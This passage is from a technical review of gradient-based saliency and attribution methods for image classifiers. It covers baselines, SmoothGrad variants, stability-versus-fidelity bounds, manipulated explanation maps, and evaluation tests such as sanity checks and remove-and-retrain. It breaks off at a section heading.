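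Completeness supports this view, since it holds for every baseline. But Cui and Fan are wrong to consider the original advice an error, because using a baseline with a near-zero score, where one is available, makes the attributions easier to interpret.

Their criticism of hidden baselines is stronger. A method that multiplies internal features by their gradients implicitly compares them with a feature map of zeros. This map may not correspond to any image, in which case the user can't know what the input is being compared with.

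### Averaging over baselines

Expected Gradients avoids relying on one baseline by averaging over many. Sarpong and Commey, who credit the method to Erion and colleagues, describe it as drawing baselines from the training distribution:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Expected Gradients averages over random baselines x′ and random fractions t between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, but the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n for n samples, as it does for SmoothGrad. The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score of the baselines. In the saturation example, baselines of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 give attributions of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the four baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives the average, 0.375.

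Black pixels can now receive credit, because most of the photographs drawn as baselines are brighter at those positions. The result instead depends on which data the user draws baselines from. The points between two photographs are still unrealistic, since the midpoint looks like a double exposure. Niwarthana and colleagues make the same objection for genetic data.

The models they study map the number of copies of each genetic variant (0, 1 or 2) to a learned vector, so a value such as 0.5 has no meaning. Their remedy is a path that connects a healthy person's genotype to the patient's through genotypes observed in the training data, with straight segments between the learned vectors. The score changes along the segments add up to the total change, so completeness holds. But two variants with the same influence can receive different attributions if they change on different segments.

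Niwarthana and colleagues tested the method on a Parkinson's disease classifier and on synthetic data with known causal variants. They report that it was more faithful than Integrated Gradients in two kinds of perturbation test and recovered planted interactions better. The segments between observed genotypes still contain unobserved points, and the method gains little if the patient's nearest neighbour in the data is as far away as the baseline.

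*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws its baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input. Averaging over them is equivalent to computing one weighted path integral, in which the weight at fraction t is the probability that a sampled baseline lies before t. With uniform sampling, this weight is t itself:

PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ t · ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

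The method needs no more computation than Integrated Gradients, but it loses standard completeness. Its attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score along the line. In the saturation example this average is 0.75, so the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25. The weighting reduces the contribution of gradients near the baseline, which are the only informative ones when the score has saturated near the input.

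Kamalov and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of an attribution to a third if the gradient along the path consists of a smooth signal plus white noise. They tested this on a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoidal function of three variables, adding artificial noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials per function. The variance fell to between 33% and 34% of its original value, as predicted.

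The lower variance is weak evidence of a cleaner explanation, because the weighting shrinks the signal too. For a linear function, the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. Dividing an ordinary Integrated Gradients map by two would cut the variance further, to a quarter, without changing the map's pattern. The weighting helps if the gradient grows steadily from zero towards the input, where it lowers the relative noise by about 13%. The experiments did not include a trained network, so they can't show which case is more typical.

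### Entropy-regularised weights

Myana, Jha and Wu keep the path but divide the score differently in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). At each step, they measure the change in score and give feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for that feature and τ is a temperature. These are the most even shares possible for a given weighted average of the squared gradients. A low temperature concentrates the attribution on the features with the largest gradients, and a high one spreads it almost equally.

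The shares add up to 1 at every step and the changes in score add up to the total change, so the attributions are complete with any number of steps, even one. But a feature that has no influence also receives a share, because exp(0) is 1. For the score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with an input of (1, 1), a baseline of zero and the recommended τ = 3, x₁ receives 0.58 and x₂ receives 0.42. All shares are also positive, so a feature that raises the score during a step and one that lowers it receive attributions of the same sign.

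The main experiments used six ImageNet networks with 200 steps and a black baseline. In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their attribution, the method was about as good as the strongest alternative, leading it by 0.44% on average. Its maps matched object outlines about 28% better than those of the next-best method, and Myana and colleagues report that stability improved about 55-fold on average. Results were similar for five networks on a dataset of cat and dog photographs.

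The size of the stability gain depends heavily on how it is measured. Myana and colleagues added small random changes to the inputs, without varying the training sample, and recorded the largest change in the map. In absolute terms, this change was 31 to 200 times smaller than for the next-best method, depending on the network. Measured relative to the size of the map and of the input, it was only 1.4 to 13 times smaller. Much of the absolute gain may therefore come from smaller attribution values.

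An almost uniform map also changes little when the input changes, whatever the network computes. The theoretical guarantee has the same weakness, since the part of its bound that depends on τ shrinks as the shares become equal. In tests of different temperatures, the measured noise kept falling as τ rose, but localisation and the pixel tests were best at intermediate values.

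## Does smoothing buy stability at the cost of fidelity?

Noise averaging makes a gradient map differ from the plain gradient, but it also usually makes the map change less when the input or the trained network changes. Whether the difference from the plain gradient is a loss of fidelity depends on what the map is for. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to an infinitely small change in the input, while a smoothed map measures its response to changes about as large as the noise.

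### Three kinds of stability

A map may change when the input changes slightly, when researchers retrain the network on another sample or with another random seed, or when someone deliberately alters the input to make the map misleading. Stability under one of these changes does not guarantee stability under the others. A linear score has the same gradient map at every input, but retraining on a different sample can change its weights and therefore the map. A map can also stay stable under random changes to the input but change substantially under a carefully chosen change of the same size. The Lipschitz bound from the section on convergence covers every input change of a given length, including deliberate ones, but not retraining.

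### Stability across training runs

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how much a map depends on the training sample. They take two training sets, S and S′, of N examples each, which differ in a single example. Each set produces a network and a map for the same test input. The reference is the average map over all training sets and training runs. They define the stability error as

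sup E[‖map(S) − reference‖ − ‖map(S′) − reference‖],

where E averages over the randomness of training and sup takes the worst case over the two training sets, the test input and the class. The error can't exceed the average distance between the two maps. Ye and Farnia prove that it also limits how much further from the reference the maps of new inputs lie, on average, than those of training inputs.

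Their bounds apply to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly drawn example. Suppose training takes T steps, with a step size of at most c/t at step t. Let the loss be Lipschitz in the weights with constant L, and its gradient with constant M. With q = 1/(1 + Mc), the stability error of the plain gradient is at most

(1 + Mc)/(N − 1) · (2cL)^q · T^(1−q) · Γ,

where Γ depends on the norms of the weight matrices and the maximum length of an input. More training examples lower the bound, and more training steps raise it.

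Ye and Farnia also bound the error of Integrated Gradients. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound for the plain gradient also holds for Integrated Gradients, because no feature differs from its baseline value by more than 1.

The bound for SmoothGrad is the plain gradient's bound multiplied by (A/σ)^q, where σ is the noise level and A depends on the weight norms. The dependence on σ comes from the same bound used for replacing the ReLU with softplus. If retraining changes the score by at most δ at every input, the expected SmoothGrad map changes by at most 0.8δ/σ, but this condition does not bound the change in the plain gradient.

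Ye and Farnia describe the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent q makes it weaker. Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% if Mc = 1, but by only 7% if Mc = 9. Their worst-case estimate of M is very large for images, about 10⁸ for a ten-layer network whose weight matrices all have norm 1 and a 224 × 224 colour image with every value at 0.5. With any ordinary step size, q is then practically zero and σ hardly affects the bound.

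The factor is also below 1 only when σ exceeds A, which is about 0.11 for this network. The bound also requires the user to rescale noisy copies so that their length stays below a fixed limit, a step that ordinary SmoothGrad lacks. Without this step, the error would not always vanish as σ grows. For example, the SmoothGrad map of a linear score equals its weights at every noise level, so it is exactly as unstable as the plain gradient.

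The price of smoothing appears in a second bound. Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and the unsmoothed map of the same network. For SmoothGrad with d features, they bound it by

Λσ√d,

where Λ is a product of weight norms that limits how fast the gradient can change. For smoothed Integrated Gradients the bound is larger by a factor of 3C + 1, where C is the maximum length of an input. The reasoning is simple, since a noise vector has an average length of at most σ√d and the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance.

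ReLU networks violate this assumption. For max(0, x), Λ is 1 and the bound is σ, but just to the right of zero the plain gradient is 1 and the noise-averaged gradient is 0.5, so the fidelity error is at least 0.5 no matter how small σ is. The theorem therefore can't explain the experimental results, which came from ReLU networks, though those results show the same trend.

### How similar are the maps of two networks?

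Ye and Farnia split each training set into two disjoint halves and trained one network on each, because changing one training example at a time and retraining would take too much computation. They used ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet, where each half had 500,000 images. As σ grew, the average distance between the two networks' smoothed maps consistently fell, while the distance between each network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps consistently rose.

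The drop in distance between maps is weak evidence on its own, because smoothing usually shrinks the gradient. Halving the values in two maps halves the distance between them without making their patterns more alike. Two measures of pattern give better evidence. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps. The overlap score is the number of pixels that appear in both maps' top 500, divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives some results for 15% noise and 100 noisy copies, with the unsmoothed value first.

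| What differs between the networks | Method | SSIM | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Plain gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Plain gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet50, Swin-T) | Plain gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
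| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing raised the overlap in all 16 comparisons and SSIM in 13. SSIM stayed the same for the plain gradients of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T and fell in the two cases shown. By both measures, the patterns were most alike at an intermediate noise level.

Agreement remains low even after smoothing. An overlap of 0.122 means that two networks of the same architecture share roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with 57 before smoothing and about 5 by chance in a 224 × 224 image. Someone using such a map to learn which pixels matter for a class in general would get a largely different answer from a second network.

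Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ by purpose. Debugging a misclassification calls for high fidelity, because the user wants to find the quirks of one network. Discovering a pattern in the data, such as the part of a scan that indicates a disease, calls for stability. Stability is necessary but not sufficient for this second purpose, since a map that showed only the edges of the image would be identical across networks.

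### Which fluctuations a smoothed map shows

The two bounds treat the noise level as a dial between stability and fidelity. A frequency analysis describes more exactly what the dial does. Any reasonably well-behaved score is a sum of waves, where frequency refers to how fast the score oscillates as the input values change, and not to fine detail in the picture. As earlier sections showed, the gradient amplifies a wave in proportion to its frequency ω, and noise averaging damps it. A SmoothGrad map therefore weights each wave by

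|ω| exp(−σ²ω²/2).

For positive ω, the derivative of this weight is (1 − σ²ω²) exp(−σ²ω²/2), so the weight rises until ω = 1/σ and falls beyond it. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a combination a band-pass filter. Doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map weights most, for example from 10 at σ = 0.1 to 5 at σ = 0.2.

This can reverse a ranking. The score sin(5x₁) + sin(20x₂) contains one slow and one fast wave of equal height. At (0, 0), its expected SmoothGrad maps are:

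| σ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 4.85 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.41 | 2.71 |
| 0.2 | 3.03 | 0.007 |

The second feature looks more than twice as important as the first at σ = 0.05 and irrelevant at σ = 0.2, though each map is correct for its noise level.

Mehrpanah and colleagues claim the same for SmoothGrad-Squared. For two pixels that contribute equally in total but at different frequencies, they derive that the higher-frequency pixel ranks higher at low noise and lower at high noise. The method can therefore produce contradictory rankings, depending on the σ a user chooses.

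The conclusion is correct, but the derivation is wrong because it smooths the gradient before squaring it, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares it first. The resulting formula makes the contribution of every wave vanish as σ grows. For sin(ωx), however, the mean squared gradient approaches ω²/2, because squared gradients are never negative and so can't cancel.

Direct calculation shows that increasing the noise can reverse the ranking of two features. For the score sin(x₁) + cos(3x₂) at (0, 0), SmoothGrad-Squared gives x₁ 0.99 and x₂ 0.74 at σ = 0.1, but 0.96 and 2.31 at σ = 0.2. The added noise raises the attribution of x₂, the faster-varying feature, although the published formula predicts the opposite. The cosine is flat at the input, so its steep slopes affect the average only when the noise is large enough to reach them.

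Mehrpanah and colleagues propose SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Users no longer have to choose a single noise level σ, but someone must still choose the distribution. They also suggest displaying the noise level at which each pixel's attribution peaks, which would reveal reversals that a single map hides.

### The gap between a smoothed map and the model

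Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their study of grainy explanations, treat a smoothed map as the exact gradient of a different function, called a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original network and the surrogate, summed over the inputs. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

For many methods, nobody can write down the surrogate, so the proxy is how much the method changes the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for grainy maps. The values below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

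| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Proxy for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same network trained with a smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad changes the graininess most where the plain gradient is grainiest, and barely changes it on the transformer. A large proxy value indicates a gap, but the proxy can miss large differences because it compares only the graininess of two maps. For example, it would still be zero if smoothing moved every highlight from the dog to the cat without changing the texture.

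### Manipulated maps

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their maps showed whatever the researchers chose. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and produced another map that spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. The method starts from an image x and a target map, and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

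‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the network's output the same, and γ balances the two. The search takes a few thousand gradient steps and clips the image to valid pixel values after each one. These steps need the derivative of the map, which is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

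An attack on VGG16 altered images so that their attribution maps closely resembled target maps, while the images themselves looked almost unchanged. It was tested on six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other architectures and CIFAR-10 gave comparable results.

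The attack works because many inputs have the same score but different gradients. In the two-region example from the first section, (0.51, 0.50) and (0.49, 0.52) both score 0.52, but their gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 1). Inputs with equal scores form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns sharply wherever the surface bends sharply. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights. The surface bends less when β is smaller. For a ReLU, β is infinite, so this result gives no bound.

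Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map with softplus in place of ReLU, with β around 1. For a single unit max(0, w·x), they proved that this is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The averaged gradient is w times the probability that a noisy copy switches the unit on. If the noise along w follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a Gaussian, this probability is exactly the slope of softplus. They stress that the equivalence holds only for one layer, but they found that the two methods gave visually similar maps for deep networks.

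Lowering β in softplus restored the original map of a manipulated image, and so did raising σ in SmoothGrad. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but both methods were still substantially more robust than the unsmoothed ones, and to a similar degree. Softplus needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50. In the two-region example, the gradient jumps from (2, −1) to (0, 1), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 reduces this to a shift from (1.06, −0.06) to (0.83, 0.17).

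Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) later found, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, that replacing the ReLUs of a trained ResNet50 with softplus reduced its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette from 77% to 10%, the level of guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions, so their users would not lose any accuracy. But if the softplus network can no longer classify images, its maps are poor evidence about how the ReLU network classifies them.

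### A certified version of SmoothGrad

Smoothed attributions that resist known attacks may still fail against better ones. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) looked for a guarantee against every input change up to a certain size. Their technique gave guarantees too weak to rule anything out for two ordinary variants of smoothing, one that rescales the noisy gradients and one that squares them. This is probably because a few gradient entries are far larger than the rest, which leaves most averages too close to zero to tell apart.

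Their Sparsified SmoothGrad replaces each noisy gradient map with ones for the highest-ranked features and zeros for all others, and then averages. With their setting of 0.1, a pixel's attribution is the share of noisy copies in which it ranks among the top tenth. For any quantity between 0 and 1 whose Gaussian average at x is p, the average at a distance h from x stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − h/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + h/σ),

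where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of 0.9 and another 0.2. Their order can't reverse until h exceeds 1.06σ, whatever the attacker does.

Levine and colleagues obtained meaningful guarantees at ImageNet scale with maps that looked about as good as SmoothGrad's, but the guarantees cover only very small changes. With σ = 0.2, the example allows a change of total length 0.21. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 0.0005 per value, or a seventh of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The ranking step also discards the size and possibly the sign of the gradient, so the result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed score.

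### When smoothing also makes the map more accurate

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dispute that stability has to cost anything. They measure instability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map φ within a radius r of the input. A constant map would be perfect by this measure, so they add a second one, called infidelity:

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

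Here I is a random perturbation whose distribution the user chooses, I·φ is the change in score that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Yeh and colleagues report that the right amount of smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. According to the more cautious summary of their theory in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023), smoothing slightly lowers sensitivity without raising infidelity, and lowers infidelity only in particular circumstances.

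This does not contradict Ye and Farnia, because they compare the smoothed map with the plain gradient, while infidelity compares a map with actual changes in the score. For Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation s, minimising infidelity amounts to the least-squares fit from the section on convergence, so the best map is the expected SmoothGrad map at noise level s. Any other map's infidelity exceeds the minimum by s² times its squared distance from the expected SmoothGrad map. For the plain gradient, that distance is what Ye and Farnia count as SmoothGrad's fidelity error.

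The size of the perturbations thus determines which map has the lower infidelity. The table shows the infidelity for the score sin(10x) at x = 0, where the plain gradient is 10 and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 1.35.

| Perturbation size s | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | Map of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 3.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The plain gradient predicts changes in the classifier's output almost perfectly for small perturbations but far worse than a map of zeros for large ones. Even the best possible map is only slightly better than zeros when perturbations are large. Yeh and colleagues prove that the optimal map approaches the plain gradient as changes to single features shrink.

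For other perturbations and attribution methods, smoothing lowers infidelity when the individual maps err in different directions, so that their errors cancel, and when the perturbation I has nearly the same effect throughout the neighbourhood. This is because the error of a smoothed map at x is the average error of the maps at neighbouring inputs, plus the average difference between the effect of I at those neighbours and its effect at x. Averaging does not reduce the first term if all the maps make the same error, as on a plateau, and the second term dominates if the neighbourhood is so wide that the effect of I varies greatly.

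A claim that smoothing improved infidelity is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbations were used to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore makes the perturbation distribution an explicit part of the definition of infidelity.

### Training a smoother model instead

Smoothing after training doesn't change the predictions, but it changes the function that the map explains. A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed score, while the classifier uses the unsmoothed score. A softplus map explains a network with the same weights but different activation functions. Training a smoother network avoids this mismatch, because the map is then the plain gradient of the network that makes the predictions. That map provides no information about the old network, and the new one has to be good enough to replace it.

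*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests adversarial training with and without a smoothing block, which blurs the network's feature maps after the first block of layers. The three values in each table cell are for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. All saliency maps are plain gradients. Output-side instability relates the change in the saliency map to the change in the network's scores.

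| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable under input noise, and the smoothing block helped further. But adversarial training also raised output-side instability on every dataset, and the smoothing block only partly reversed this, by just 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Adversarial training makes the scores less sensitive to the input, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before.

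The loss of accuracy is more serious, at about 10 percentage points on two datasets and almost 30 on ImageNette. In the accompanying study, 65 graduate students looked at maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and rated on a five-point scale whether they trusted the classification. Ratings rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with the smoothing block. The cleaner maps thus increased the students' trust, even though the networks that produced them make about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one.

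Training for smoother gradients does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared seven options by training ResNet50 from scratch on Imagenette. For each image, they searched for the small change that rotated the gradient map the most while leaving the output almost unchanged. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36° between the original and changed maps, and 0.10 to about 6°.

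| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A large learning rate has a similar effect without extra computation, because gradient descent with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply in the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a loss that is flatter in the weights is also flatter in the input, which makes the direction of the gradient map harder to change. Training with the penalty worked about as well but took roughly four times as long.

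In the last row, the most stable map belongs to the network that only guesses, so a study of stability should also report accuracy. The learning-rate result is promising but narrow. The proof requires a twice differentiable loss, which ReLU networks lack, and the sensitivities vary widely between images. The higher accuracy also suggests that the ordinary network's learning rate was too low, so a well-tuned network may have less to gain. On the transformer ViT-B/16, whose maps were already stable, a variant of the method lowered sensitivity only from 0.11 to 0.07, while accuracy rose from 67% to 73%.

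## How do smoothed maps compare with other saliency methods when tested?

A stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels, so researchers have also tested saliency methods against one another. The results for smoothed maps depend heavily on the SmoothGrad variant and on the test's definition of a correct map.

### What the rival methods compute

Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer. For a 224 × 224 image, this layer often has 7 × 7 cells, so the enlarged map is smooth but coarse.

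Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, so its result is no longer the derivative of the score. For the score max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is always zero, the method discards the second term's negative gradient and returns 1 for every positive x.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, by a rule that differs between versions.

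Occlusion can cover a whole image region at a time instead of a single pixel. If two regions carry the same information, covering only one may not change the classifier's output, so both look irrelevant.

LIME fits a simple model to the scores of perturbed inputs. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that the user has to choose how complex this model can be, for example how many features it can use.

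SHAP estimates Shapley values. Calculating them exactly requires the score for every subset of features, or about a million subsets for 20 image regions, so Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets. The user also has to decide how to fill in an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing its value independently of the other features and drawing it conditionally on them. The two choices generally agree only if the features are independent.

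| Method | Access to the model | Passes per map | Reference value | Meaning of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | Change in score per unit of the feature |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | n forward, n backward (often 50) | None, but a noise level | Average slope under noise |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | m forward, m backward (often 20 to 300) | Baseline | Part of the change in score from the baseline |
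| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, altered at each ReLU | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | No exact meaning |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | None set by the user | Relative weight of a coarse region |
| LRP | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | Implied by the rule | Part of the score |
| Occlusion | Scores only | 1 forward per region, plus 1 | Replacement value | Fall in score when the region is covered |
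| LIME | Scores only | 1 forward per sample | Perturbation rule | Weight in a local linear fit |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores only | 1 forward per subset | Reference data | Part of the change in score from the reference |

Occlusion with 16 × 16 patches takes 197 forward passes for a 224 × 224 image, while covering every pixel separately takes 50,177. SmoothGrad gives a value for every pixel with about 50 forward and backward passes, but it can't explain a model that has no gradients, such as a decision tree.

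### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every layer was randomised. On a hand radiograph, guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and from one with random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed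 similar, but the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps both differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. SmoothGrad should also respond to random weights, because it averages ordinary gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it displayed, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

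A map from an untrained network can still resemble the image. The first study explains this with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the edge stands out whatever the weights are. SmoothGrad maps of this network show edges too. Taking absolute values, as users often do for photographs, removes the sign that would help to tell a trained network from a random one, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad maps have no sign to begin with.

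Passing the test is a weak requirement, since a map of freshly drawn random numbers would also change completely. Noisy methods have an advantage, because noise lowers the correlation between any two maps. *Investigating sanity checks* suggests that randomising the weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Part of the change in a gradient map may therefore come from added noise.

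*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, so failing the test is not conclusive either. If an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

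### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should destroy the information a classifier needs. But a trained network may also fail because it has never seen images with missing pixels. The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, addresses this. Hooker and colleagues replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images. They then trained five new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each modified dataset. The lower the accuracy after retraining, the better the map is judged to be.

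Retraining makes a large difference to accuracy after pixels are removed. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet images. After 90% of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. Hooker and colleagues confirmed the problem on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed constant until they began to remove the informative ones.

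They applied the test to ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The variants of SmoothGrad performed very differently:

- **Plain SmoothGrad** did worse than a random ranking. It also did worse than a single map when applied to the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.
- **SmoothGrad-Squared** did far better than a random ranking and than a single map, on all three datasets.
- **VarGrad** performed much like SmoothGrad-Squared.

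The single maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were worse than random and no better than an edge detector that does not use the network.

Part of plain SmoothGrad's poor result may come from how the pixels were ranked. Squaring a single map moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring does not change the order of absolute values, so the original rankings probably used signed values. A pixel with a gradient of −5 would then rank below one with a gradient of 0.1, although the score is much more sensitive to the first pixel. The test also averaged only 15 noisy copies, which leaves a standard error of about 26% of the derivative's standard deviation.

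The test has its own weakness, because the retrained network can learn to predict the class from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) both describe this problem. If a map precisely traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, so accuracy stays high and the map looks poor. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes ROAD, a variant that fills in the missing pixels with noisy linear estimates so that their positions are harder to detect. ROAD can also skip retraining, which cuts the running time by up to 99%.

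Both versions also give blurry maps an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Accuracy was 71% when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither mask contains any information about the network, but scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

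They then blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. To see how this can happen, suppose an input consists of two coin flips and the label equals the first. A map that highlights the first flip for some models and the second for others depends on the model, but the label can often still be determined after the highlighted flip is removed. A processed map that always highlights the first flip contains no information about the model, yet without that flip the label can never be determined.

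This objection applies to the best results for smoothing. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. The advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come partly from the shape of the area they remove. The same may be true of Grad-CAM, which did well in ROAR tests on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). The second paper proposed smoothness as a possible reason and blurred the maps from its own method, which then performed about as well as Grad-CAM's.

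### Shifting the input

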